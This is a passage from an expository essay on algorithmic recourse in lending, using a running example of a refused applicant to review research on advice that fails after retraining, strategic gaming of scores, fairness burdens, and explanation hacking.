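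Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, also used the German records, logistic regression and Wachter and colleagues' method. They found that about 46% of the advice failed, compared with 3.9% in the earlier study. Such a large gap between similar tests suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on how researchers prepare the data and fit the models. The studies show that retraining can make advice fail, but a lender would have to measure its own failure rate.

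Rawal and colleagues also proved that advice that is easier to follow has a higher expected chance of failing if the update moves the model's boundary by a small random amount.

### Replacement by an equally accurate model

A bank may also change models when the data haven't changed. Equally accurate models can decide the same person's case differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. This might give Ana grounds to dispute the original refusal, but it also means that advice based on just one model may not work if the bank switches to another.

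Suppose the bank has a second formula that predicts repayment equally well, with a threshold of 11:

score = 3 × income (in units of £10,000) + 1 × years in current job − 2 × open debts

Ana scores 9 and the bank would refuse her under this formula too, but the two formulas disagree about what would help.

| What Ana changes | Original formula (needs 10) | Second formula (needs 11) |
|---|---|---|
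| £10,000 more income | 10, approved | 12, approved |
| Eight more months in the job | 10, approved | 9.7, refused |
| One more year in the job | 11, approved | 10, refused |
| Repays the debt | 12, approved | 11, approved |

The extra year was safer than the raise when the threshold went up, but under the second formula it fails and the raise passes comfortably. A margin under one model therefore doesn't guarantee a margin under another.

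Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, used two sets of consumer-credit records to test whether advice generated from one model also worked on others with similar error rates. Two of their methods searched for the smallest change, while a third searched for profiles resembling people whom the model had correctly classed as good borrowers. The third method's advice worked on the other models more often in almost every comparison, but it required larger changes.

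For example, one refused applicant had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four payments more than 90 days late. Ustun and colleagues' integer program recommended a profile with one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late. The third method recommended a profile with no late payments. Most credit models would favour someone who pays on time, whereas the first recommendation relied on a quirk of one model. The profile with no late payments is safer, but it is still poor advice for next month because the applicant cannot undo a late payment.

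### Small errors in the person's record

Advice can fail even if the model stays the same. Ana might stop work two weeks before the eight months are up, or the bank might have recorded her start date wrongly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that, under common assumptions, an arbitrarily small error in a person's features can invalidate the easiest advice. They assume that larger changes take more effort, that anyone who can make a change can also make part of it, and that each person's background factors add to their features. Under these conditions, the easiest action stops exactly at the threshold, so even a tiny error can leave the person short of it.

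Ana's debt does not meet the second condition. She cannot remove half an entry from her record, so repaying the debt takes her to 12 points, not 10. Her other two routes can take her to exactly 10, which leaves no margin.

In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, errors of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate advice. The researchers searched for the most damaging errors, so this does not show how often ordinary slips would matter. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) comes closer to showing this by making small changes to the recommended profiles, to represent people who follow advice imprecisely. Advice from existing methods failed up to 50% of the time on average, and the highest failure rate was 61%. A rate near one half is expected for people exactly at a threshold, since a random error is about as likely to push them below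 it as above it.

### Aiming beyond the threshold

The usual remedy is robust recourse, which is advice with a safety margin. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that when the scoring formula is linear, like the one Ana's bank uses, and the causal equations are linear too, protecting people against errors in their records is the same as giving ordinary advice with a higher threshold. Suppose Ana's income could be wrong by £1,000 and her time in the job by a tenth of a year (about five weeks). These errors could lower her score by up to 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the bank should advise her as if she needed 10.5 points, which means waiting ten months instead of eight.

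Protecting her against retraining requires a margin for changes in the weights. Upadhyay and colleagues look for the profile x″ that solves this problem:

arg min over x″, max over δ: loss(M_δ(x″), 1) + λc(x, x″)

Here δ is a possible change to the model, within limits that somebody has to set, and M_δ is the model after that change. The loss is large when the changed model is far from approving the recommended profile. The function c measures the effort of reaching that profile from the person's actual profile x, and λ sets how heavily that effort counts. The search repeatedly finds the change in weights that would hurt the current recommendation most, then adjusts the recommendation to withstand it.

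Suppose each weight in Ana's formula might change by up to 0.2. In the worst case, points for income and job tenure would fall to 1.8 and 2.8 per unit, and the penalty for each debt would rise to 4.2. The raise would leave her with 8.6 points and the extra year with 9.6, but repaying the debt would give her 11. If she preferred to wait, she would need almost 14 months instead of eight to be safe.

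The next table shows how Upadhyay and colleagues' method performed with logistic regression. Each cell lists the average effort, measured as the total change in rescaled features, and then the share of advice that still worked with the new model.

| Records | Wachter and colleagues' method | Ustun and colleagues' method | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, before and after correction | 1.02; 54% | 0.85; 53% | 3.13; 94% |
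| Californian small-business loans, earlier and later | 3.57; 31% | 1.50; 16% | 3.14; 98% |
| Portuguese students, one school and another | 8.37; 29% | 5.29; 43% | 10.88; 67% |

The robust advice was far more dependable, but it took two to four times as much effort as the advice from Ustun and colleagues' method, and a third of it still failed for the students. It protects only against changes within the assumed limits, and a lender that sets wider limits will ask more of its applicants. Some of them will make the extra effort unnecessarily, because the model does not change or changes in their favour.

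Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the burden of making advice robust falls entirely on the applicant. They also prove that there may be no robust advice for anyone, even when everyone has ordinary recourse. They therefore shift part of the burden to the decision-maker, who trains the model to rely more on features people can change and to behave more like a linear formula near real cases. With this method they found robust advice for more people than with ordinary training, and following it generally took similar or less effort. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the five datasets and did not fall on the other three.

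### Many people following the same advice

Advice can cause the model to change, but robust methods treat such changes as independent of the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Rejected applicants could therefore study for a degree or post more code. Studying would teach them something, but they could instead use software to post trivial changes every day. If many applicants do this, GitHub activity will stop indicating skill and the next model may ignore it, in which case the advice to post more code will no longer work.

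König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best model after retraining still accepts everyone who followed the advice and whom the original model would have accepted. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. In Ana's case, suppose long service is only a sign of a steady borrower, and hundreds of refused applicants stay in their jobs just to qualify for a loan. Long service will then predict repayment less well, and retraining might cut its weight from 3 to 2. After her extra year, Ana would have 8 points, the same score as when the bank first refused her.

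Advice can fail after it is followed if it targets effects of the quality the model predicts, such as GitHub activity, instead of its causes. König and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse with a method that recommends only changes to causes. In a test based on college admissions, retraining the model reduced the acceptance rate by nearly 80% among people who had followed the first two kinds of advice. It left the rate for the third unchanged, as it did in all their artificial datasets. Because they deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so that the first two methods would target effects, the experiment shows how severe the problem can become but not how common it is.

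Even advice to change a cause can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree, and each applicant has a hidden level of independence, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their level is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are. The model accepts degree holders, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

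All the rejected applicants have a level of 0.55 or less. If they get degrees, only those between 0.45 and 0.55, about 18% of them, become qualified. If the applicants who followed the advice make up a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people among degree holders drops from 55% to about 43%. A model that requires at least a 50% chance of being qualified would now reject every degree holder, including those who had never needed advice. The share drops even though the degree helped some people, because the advice sent only the less independent applicants to get one.

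König and colleagues prove that advice to change only the causes of the outcome avoids this problem if the hidden influences are drawn again before the second decision, or if people's features reveal as much about those influences after they act as before. A bank would need a good causal model to know whether either condition holds.

### Competition for limited places

Advice can also fail because many people follow it, even without any retraining. Suppose Ana's bank can fund only 100 loans, and exactly 100 applicants score 10 or more, 60 of whom score at least 11. If 40 refused applicants then follow advice that takes them to 11, 100 people will have 11 or more, and the bank will raise its threshold to 11. It will then refuse Ana, who got her raise and has 10 points, as well as the 40 people with between 10 and 11 points whom it would have approved before.

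*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies this process with a fixed scoring model and a fixed share of places. When refused applicants aimed for the original threshold, they spent effort but as a group gained hardly any more acceptances than if they had done nothing. Higher targets worked better. With California income records and targets tailored to each person, allowing larger changes raised the share of refused applicants who were later accepted from 9.6% to 51.4%, but average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the larger limit, giving everyone the same target achieved about the same result with an average effort of 0.61, so tailoring was not worth the extra effort there.

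Jabbari's method can also recommend that some people do nothing. On one artificial dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target rather than a selected group raised the share of people accepted only from 13.9% to 14.4%, and more than doubled the effort wasted by people who still failed. Selecting people therefore saves effort, but it gives the decision-maker power over who gets to try. On a set of American income records, the method recommended action to about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women.

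The results cover a single round of applications, and in most of the experiments everyone followed the advice. Competition probably matters more for university places and jobs than for loans, since a bank can sometimes find more money to lend.

### A second decision under partly new conditions

Causal methods usually calculate what would have happened if the person had acted differently before the *first* decision. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that recourse leads to a second decision, and that some hidden conditions may have changed by then. They imagine a student who fails an exam after not attending office hours and is told to attend them before a retake in two weeks. The student's ability will probably be the same at the retake, but their sleep and stress may differ.

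The first score is f(x₀, u), where x₀ means no office hours and u stands for all the hidden conditions. Earlier causal methods predict the second score as f(x₁, u), with office hours and the same hidden conditions. Plečko and colleagues instead use f(x₁, u\*), where u\* is related to u but may differ from it. If the student first scored 48 and office hours add three marks, the earlier methods predict 51, just above the pass mark of 50. A bad night that costs two marks would lower the score to 49, and the student would fail.

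The same problem affects Karimi and colleagues' example of the applicant who needs a salary of $85,000. They assume that the personal part of the applicant's savings stays at $2,500. If an unexpected bill reduces it to $2,000, the bank balance will be $27,500 instead of $28,000, and the lender's total will fall $2,500 below the approval threshold.

How well the first result predicts the second depends on how much of u carries over. Plečko and colleagues describe conditions under which hidden influences have the same overall distribution before and after the action, even though an individual's may change. Under these conditions, they can estimate the effects of advice from ordinary records if they also assume a particular mathematical link, Frank's copula, between a person's first and second results. With data on the same people before and after they act, they can estimate the strength of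 that link and test whether the assumption fits. For cases where it doesn't, they offer a method that learns from the paired data without assuming Frank's copula.

A bank could collect such pairs from people who reapply, but it would have to adjust for who comes back, since people who feel they have succeeded are probably more likely to. It should also compare them with people who did not follow the advice, because conditions can change in an applicant's favor too. A student who failed after a bad night might pass the retake without attending any office hours.

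### Similar people, opposite advice

In this literature, an explanation is also called "robust" if a small change in someone's data never makes it change abruptly. This seems reasonable, since similar people should get similar advice. Without this kind of robustness, a minor correction to Ana's file could reverse the advice she had been following for months. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can always be robust in this sense and also provide recourse.

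Suppose a lender offers small loans of up to £5,000 and secured loans of at least £15,000, but nothing in between. Applicants are willing to change the amount they request by up to £6,000. Someone who asks for £8,000 has to ask for less, and someone who asks for £12,000 has to ask for more. Between £9,000 and £11,000, either change would work. If the advice changed gradually from "less" to "more" as the request rose, at some point in that range it would be "change nothing", which would leave the applicant without a loan, so advice that helps everyone has to switch abruptly.

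The theorem covers explanations that give each person a single direction of change, including a counterfactual. It assumes that:

- people can move only a limited distance from their current features;
- whether a change is good enough depends only on the model's outputs before and after it;
- some change in output would be good enough, while staying at the same output would sometimes not be;
- the permitted profiles include a straight line longer than the distance people can move.

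Under these assumptions, there is always some continuous model for which no explanation method can both be robust and point everyone who has a workable route towards one.

Despite the paper's title, this does not apply to every model. The two aims are compatible if people can change their features freely and the set of approved profiles is convex, meaning that any mixture of two approved profiles is also approved. A linear formula like the one Ana's bank uses produces a convex set. But Fokkema and colleagues show that adding a single squared term can be enough to create the conflict, so they expect it with most models that organisations use.

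They think recourse should take priority when the two conflict. They also suggest giving people several options, because a list can change gradually even when a single recommendation cannot. Applicants requesting close to £10,000 would see both options, while those requesting amounts further away would see only one. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien recommended the same practice for a different reason.

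### Promising to honour the advice

The bank could promise to approve Ana if she does what it recommends, instead of asking her to aim higher. Rawal and colleagues describe advice as such a promise, and warn that breaking it would harm applicants and damage the decision-maker's credibility. A promise moves the risk of a changed model from Ana to the bank, which decides when to retrain and can spread any losses over many loans.

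Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that keeping the promise may hurt both sides. In their example, someone reaches the savings target a bank set, but their working hours have fallen in the meantime. If the model correctly predicts that this person will probably default, lending to them could cost the bank money and leave the borrower bankrupt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore prefer to build a margin into the advice from the start.

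Their objection is convincing when the applicant's situation has worsened, but less so when only the model has changed. The bank could make its promise conditional on the rest of Ana's record staying the same, and set an expiry date, much as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's sample notice gives people a deadline. If the bank has only switched to an equally accurate model, it has little basis for calling the new verdict on Ana better. A margin would still help people who fall slightly short of the advice, because a promise to those who follow it exactly would not cover them.

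Because applicants compete for places, the bank would have to either reserve places for people who follow its advice, at the expense of other applicants, or make fewer promises. Applicants also might not be able to enforce a promise. Pawelczyk and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no legal framework for people when the advice they were given becomes harder to follow after a model changes.

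A bank that had to keep its promises would lose the most money on advice that raises scores without making repayment more likely, because it would have to lend to people it expects to default. It would therefore have good reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay.

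## Whether the advice improves people's circumstances or only their scores

Ana can get the debt off her record by paying it off, or by moving it into a relative's name while still making the payments herself. Either way, the bank's formula gives her 12 points and she gets the loan. But if she only moves the debt, she owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay the bank. Moving the debt is gaming, which means changing the recorded features so that the score rises but the quality it should predict does not. Improvement is a change in that quality. The counterfactual "with no open debts, you would have been approved" is true whichever she does.

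### A game between the bank and its applicants

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a contest between two players, Jury and Contestant. Its first example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count books to predict success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

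Jury (the bank) publishes a rule f, and Contestant (the applicant) then chooses which profile to present. Someone with original profile x picks the profile y that maximises:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f is 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and c is the cost of changing from profile x to profile y. Approval is worth two units more than refusal, so a refused applicant changes profile only if the change costs less than two units. The bank wants its decisions to be correct for people's *original* profiles, and it can allow for the changes in advance because it knows how people will respond.

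*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold that rises from 50 to 52. Ana's bank could do something similar. Suppose scores are whole numbers, and everyone with 10 points or more would repay and nobody else would. Each extra point costs £400 to fake and a loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant, so applicants will fake at most two points.

| Original score | Would repay? | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 12 |
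|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Ana) | No | Pays £800, approved | Refused |
| 9 | No | Pays £400, approved | Refused |
| 10 | Yes | Approved | Pays £800, approved |
| 11 | Yes | Approved | Pays £400, approved |

With the higher threshold, the bank makes no mistakes, but people who would have repaid now have to fake points to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues show that a decision-maker who knows the costs can learn a nearly optimal rule from past cases if the costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) still starts from the same game, though it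 questions whether people respond so rationally.

A limitation that matters more for recourse is that the standard version of the game assumes true outcomes stay the same when features change, as *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out. On that assumption, Ana would be gaming the bank even if she paid off her debt.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop this assumption. They define the improvement that a rule f encourages as the average change in the true outcome Y when people respond to the rule:

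I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

They say the rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. The company's records might look the same in both cases.

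Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that reward improvement requires solving this kind of causal problem. If a procedure could find such a rule whenever one exists and report failure otherwise, the company could use it to learn whether contributions affect skill. The company would make skill the target and specify that people can change only their contributions. Finding a rule would mean that contributions affect skill, and failure would mean that skill affects contributions. Repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables would reveal the direction of every link. Ordinary records are generally not enough to determine those directions, so the procedure would need causal knowledge from another source.

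The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. It implies that plausible guesses about what to reward are risky, though a decision-maker can still run experiments to find out how to reward improvement. Miller and colleagues give the example of rewarding employees for punctuality, which seems likely to raise productivity, although the evidence suggests otherwise.

A bank cannot avoid the problem just by removing every feature that does not cause repayment. Paying bills on time may only be a sign of a well-run budget, but if the easiest way to pay on time is to budget well, rewarding punctuality encourages improvement. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) adds that the same recorded feature can change with or without a real improvement. Ana's debt count falls by one whether she pays the debt off or moves it, so the bank has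 to consider what she does as well as which feature changes.

### Recommending only what changes the outcome

The bank could keep its model and be more selective about its advice. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. The easiest way for a visitor to get a better prediction may be to take cough drops, which don't treat the infection. The causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues accounts for how features affect one another, but it can also recommend cough drops because it aims only to change the prediction.

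König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup aim to change the outcome instead:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

For Ana, Y = 1 means that she would repay, and γ is the minimum chance of repayment that the advice has to achieve. Moving the debt into a relative's name can never achieve it. Paying the debt off could, but it might not if it used up all her savings.

The bank can estimate that chance in two ways. If it has a full set of causal equations, it can infer Ana's hidden circumstances from her record and make an estimate for her personally. If it knows only which variables affect which, it can estimate the average effect for people who match her on every feature the action leaves unchanged. The second method is less precise and assumes no unmeasured common causes.

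Advice that does not have to satisfy the bank's current model can still get most people who follow it approved, provided the model's predictions remain correct on average after people act. Suppose the advice gives people a 95% chance of repaying, and the bank approves anyone whose predicted chance exceeds 50%. The predictions for people who follow the advice must then average 95%. If more than a tenth of them had predictions of 50% or below, the average would be under 95% even if everyone else were at 100%, so at least 90% must be approved. In general, if the advice gives people a chance γ of repaying, the share approved at any threshold t is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t).

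Advice that targets causes helps keep the predictions correct, although König and colleagues showed in their later work on hidden influences that retraining can still undermine it. For the personal version of the advice, the bank needs a separate predictor that also accounts for the person's original record and what they did.

The 2022 study compared this method with ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse in four simulated settings. In the three settings where gaming was possible, the new method reliably led to improvement, while the other two led to almost none. Other models of similar accuracy also usually approved people who followed the new method's advice, but rejected most people who followed the other advice. However, the simulations gave the method correct causal knowledge, which a bank would rarely have, and its advice took more effort to follow.

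An accurate model should give better scores to people whose circumstances have really improved, even if the bank has not promised to honour its advice. But like other recourse, the advice does not help people contest the original decision. König and colleagues therefore suggest also giving them a range of explanations, including ones that mention features they cannot change, such as their country of origin.

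Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study how the model and the advice could develop together. The bank chooses weights for its features, people follow its advice, and their features and true outcomes change according to a causal model. The bank then refits the weights to the new data and repeats the process. Avasarala and colleagues prove that the weights eventually stop changing if people do not respond too strongly to each set of weights.

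In their tests on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, refitting stabilised at every strength of response they tried. On partly artificial loan data, it did not stabilise when responses were strong. A model that allowed for people's responses predicted better than one that ignored them, and its advantage grew as responses became stronger. The researchers had to assume that the bank knows the causal model, and they used scores from a fitted model as the Taiwanese outcomes instead of observing repayments. Their advice still maximises the predicted score minus the effort, so it leads to improvement only to the extent that the weights reward it.

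### When recourse leads to more wrong decisions

Even advice that improves people's chances of repaying can make a bank's decisions less accurate. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) compare two extremes. In the "compliant" case, people who reach a new profile become as likely to repay as others who already have it. In the "defiant" case, their chance of repaying does not change, whether they meant to game the system or followed the advice in good faith.

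Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, and the bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance. The easiest advice brings them all exactly to the 50% threshold.

| | Would repay | Decision | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without recourse | 10 | All refused | 10 |
| With recourse, compliant case | 50 | All approved | 50 |
| With recourse, defiant case | 10 | All approved | 90 |

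The bank was fairly sure about these people when it refused them, but the advice has moved them to the point where it is least sure. Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse always increases errors in both the compliant and defiant cases if the model is as accurate as possible, the threshold is 50%, and larger changes take more effort, so that people stop at the threshold. If the model is good but not as accurate as possible, errors rise in the defiant case when the people who follow the advice were more likely to default than to repay. In the compliant case, the majority of likely defaulters must be somewhat larger, depending on how far the model's threshold is from a true 50% chance.

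In an artificial example where everyone followed the advice, errors rose from about 10% to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case. Fokkema and colleagues then used three sets of real records and assumed that people really improved. Errors usually rose on the census and home-equity records. With Wachter and colleagues' method on census records, however, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for a model that combines decision trees. Results on the consumer credit records were inconclusive, partly because several of the models did worse than approving everyone. Nobody could observe what would have happened to people after the recommended changes, so the researchers estimated it with another model.

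The error count exaggerates the harm in the compliant case. A 50% threshold makes sense for a bank that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. The gains from the 50 repaid loans would then offset the losses from the 50 defaults, leaving the bank no worse off than if it had refused everyone, and 40 more people would be able to repay. But defaulting could seriously harm the other 50 borrowers, and in the defiant case 90 would default.

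A more demanding target could avoid the problem. If the advice gave all 100 people a 95% chance of repaying, only about five would default, fewer than the ten people the bank originally refused by mistake. With a 75% target, about 25 would default. Improvement-focused recourse would therefore reduce errors in this example only if the target were above 90%. Fokkema and colleagues point out that existing methods that move people further past the threshold do not aim for a particular probability of the true outcome, so they would avoid the problem only by luck.

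The bank might also raise its threshold so that only people it would have approved anyway can reach it. In the defiant case, its decisions would be the same as without recourse, and everyone's effort would be wasted. In the compliant case, the same people would get loans, but some would first have to reduce their risk of default, so the bank would make fewer errors. Ana would gain nothing, because the bank would still refuse her.

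Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide use unless it is nearly always beneficial. Their results are a strong argument against advice that takes people only as far as the decision threshold, but a weaker one against advice that aims for a high chance of repayment.

### Who pays to pass

When the bank raised its threshold from 10 to 12 to stop gaming, people with 10 or 11 points had to raise their scores to be approved. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost that people who deserve approval must bear to get it. They prove that if a decision-maker becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming, the social burden must rise, provided that people face higher costs to reach profiles with a better chance of repayment. They recommend a compromise between ignoring gaming and preventing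 as much of it as possible.

The burden of raising a credit score may fall unevenly even if each point is equally hard for everyone to gain. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold for a loan therefore increased the burden on creditworthy black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to gain a point, so they could show the direction of the effect but not its size.

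Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study the case where some people also pay more for the same change. Suppose each extra point costs poorer applicants £600 instead of £400, perhaps because they have to borrow the money, so they will buy one point but not two. A threshold of 12 is still right for richer applicants, but the bank would wrongly refuse poorer ones who start with 10 points. A threshold of 11 would be right for poorer applicants, but the bank would wrongly approve richer ones who start with 9. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, any sensible rule that treats both groups alike can make only two kinds of mistake: wrongly approving members of the advantaged group and wrongly refusing members of the disadvantaged one.

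Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can leave both poorer and richer applicants worse off, though not that every subsidy does. Suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 11 and then pays poorer applicants £200 towards each point, so that a point costs everyone £400. The bank can now raise the threshold to 12 and make no mistakes. Poorer applicants with 10 points pay £800 instead of £600, and those with 11 pay £400 instead of nothing. Richer applicants are also worse off, so only the bank can gain.

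In these examples, people raise their scores without changing their chances of repaying. If they had to make real improvements instead, they would at least benefit from their effort, but the inequality could remain. Ana can pay off her debt quickly only if she has the money. Improvement-focused advice tends to require more effort, so a bank that adopts it should check who is able to follow it.

### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

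Companies and governments often argue that they must keep their rules secret to stop people from gaming them. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that even substantial disclosure makes gaming possible in only a narrow range of situations. They ask how closely the features are tied to what should determine the decision, how easily people can alter them, and whether doing so leads to mistaken decisions. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that the gaming argument sometimes seemed to be an excuse for avoiding a debate about trade secrets.

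Ana's income passes these tests fairly well, assuming the bank checks her payslips, because it is hard to fake and a real raise would probably make her more likely to repay. Her debt count does badly because she can change it with some paperwork and mislead the bank. Keeping the criteria secret might prevent that, but it would also stop honest applicants from learning that they should pay off their debts.

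The argument for secrecy is most convincing when a feature is a good predictor, easy to fake and hard to replace. Coughing is a useful sign of infection, so a hospital that ignored it when screening visitors could miss infected people. But if the hospital published its exact rule, infected visitors might take cough drops to pass the screening. The hospital could keep the rule secret and still recommend vaccination, which reduces the risk of infection even if everyone knows that it makes the prediction more favorable.

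Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy can also fail, because rules can leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. The formula behind American credit scores is proprietary, yet Milli and colleagues report that even creditworthy people routinely open credit lines to raise their scores. People may also differ in how much they can find out about a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research on how unfair outcomes can arise when applicants learn about a rule only from the results of people like themselves.

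Hiding a rule can even make the decision-maker less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from keeping a rule secret, and identifies conditions under which it is positive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who don't know the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. They may change their features in ways the decision-maker doesn't expect, even when no change could get them approved. In the worst case, this multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that grows with how many different profiles people can make look the same, or with how long they remember old rules. These are worst-case results for people who know the past rules, so they don't show that every bank would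 do better by publishing its formula.

Often the better remedy is to change what the model rewards. If Ana's bank looked at her monthly payments instead of the number of debts in her name, moving a debt would no longer help her. This would also be fairer to someone whose relative had taken out a loan in her name and was paying it off. Under the present formula, such a borrower loses four points for a debt that costs her nothing, and transferring it to the relative would make her score more accurate. Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further, arguing that gaming can be a legitimate way to resist and contest decisions about insurance, health and welfare.

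Some lenders use features that are much less obviously connected to repayment. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes Kenyan apps that score loan applicants by how they use their phones. The researchers gave a similar app to 1,557 people, partly to estimate how hard it is to change each habit, so that they could design a rule that accounts for gaming. If such a lender refuses someone who can afford the loan because of how she uses her phone, she may have nothing to improve. She can change her habits to suit the app or try to get the lender to reconsider.

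## Who chooses which explanation is given, and whether it is true

Ana's bank has at least three true counterfactuals to choose from: £10,000 more income, another year in the job, or no debt. Suppose she paid off the debt a year ago and the bank's file is out of date. If the bank mentions the debt, she will notice the mistake and complain. If it mentions the extra year, she may argue that her move to a permanent contract made her income safer. The bank's record of her income is correct, and few people would deny that a lender may consider income, so a bank that wants to avoid complaints will mention that.

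A bank that wants to sell something might choose a different explanation. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes an "explanation platform" that would combine explanations with programmatic advertising, in which software buys and sells advertising space. In an example from *Monetizing Explainable AI*, a job applicant learns that knowing the programming language Python would improve their chances, and a company that teaches Python might pay to appear beside that explanation. In Ana's case, a debt-consolidation firm might pay to appear beside the counterfactual about her debt, but few companies would have a reason to pay to appear beside the one about waiting a year.

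The bank also chooses which outcome the counterfactual leads to. Barocas and colleagues point out that loans come with interest rates, so the lender has to pick a rate before it can say what would have secured the loan. Suppose Ana's bank charges 15% a year to people with 10 points and 9% to people with 12. If it describes only a profile with 10 points, she may never learn that having no debt would have got her the lower rate and saved her about £300 a year on £5,000. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations meant to give applicants more power also give lenders a new kind of power, because no explanation that an applicant can use will be complete.

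### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for choosing, from several true explanations, the one that serves the decision-maker. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report only the statistically significant results. Someone who tests 20 useless drugs by the usual 5% standard has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. The calculation for that drug may be correct, but it will mislead readers who don't know about the other 19 tests.

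Similarly, if the bank mentions only income, Ana will probably assume that income was the main obstacle and that the bank would have mentioned anything else that mattered as much. She would be wrong even though the bank's statement is true, because removing the debt would have added twice as many points as the £10,000.

This can happen without dishonesty. A program that considers only actionable features would give the 65-year-old close to retirement an explanation that mentions debt and income but not age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh therefore object to making feasibility the standard for explanations. They argue that explanations should aim at understanding, so Ana should get the explanation that best conveys why the bank refused her.

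Somebody still has to decide which explanation to give. Even with Ana's simple formula, the main factor depends on whom the bank compares her with. Suppose the people it approves typically earn £45,000, have three years in the job and have no debts. Compared with them, she loses 3 points for income, 3 for time in the job and 4 for the debt, so the debt matters most. If the bank instead compares her with applicants from her town, who typically earn £50,000 and match her in everything else, income accounts for the whole difference.

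Huang and Grote object that the main reason may not be the one worth contesting. In their example, the smallest change that would have got Kenji a job is one more year of experience, but the employer's model would also have accepted him if he had been white. They argue that the effect of race should be enough for him to contest the decision, even if experience mattered more. An employer that honestly reported the main reason would tell him about his experience and leave out his race.

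Sullivan and Kasirzadeh could reply that Kenji does not understand the decision if he doesn't know that being of a different race could have reversed it. That is plausible, but then understanding sometimes requires more than the main reason. Huang and Grote offer a clearer test for what to include. A counterfactual is relevant to contesting a decision if it involves a feature that the decision-maker had no right to use and the decision depends on that feature reliably enough to justify a review. The size of the change it describes does not matter.

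### Models trained to look fair

A decision-maker can influence explanations even if it lets a standard program choose them, because it builds the model that the program searches. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, tested whether a dishonest decision-maker could hide unequal treatment this way. They imagined an auditor who measures how far people's profiles are from their counterfactuals and considers the model fair if the average distance is about the same for two groups, such as men and women.

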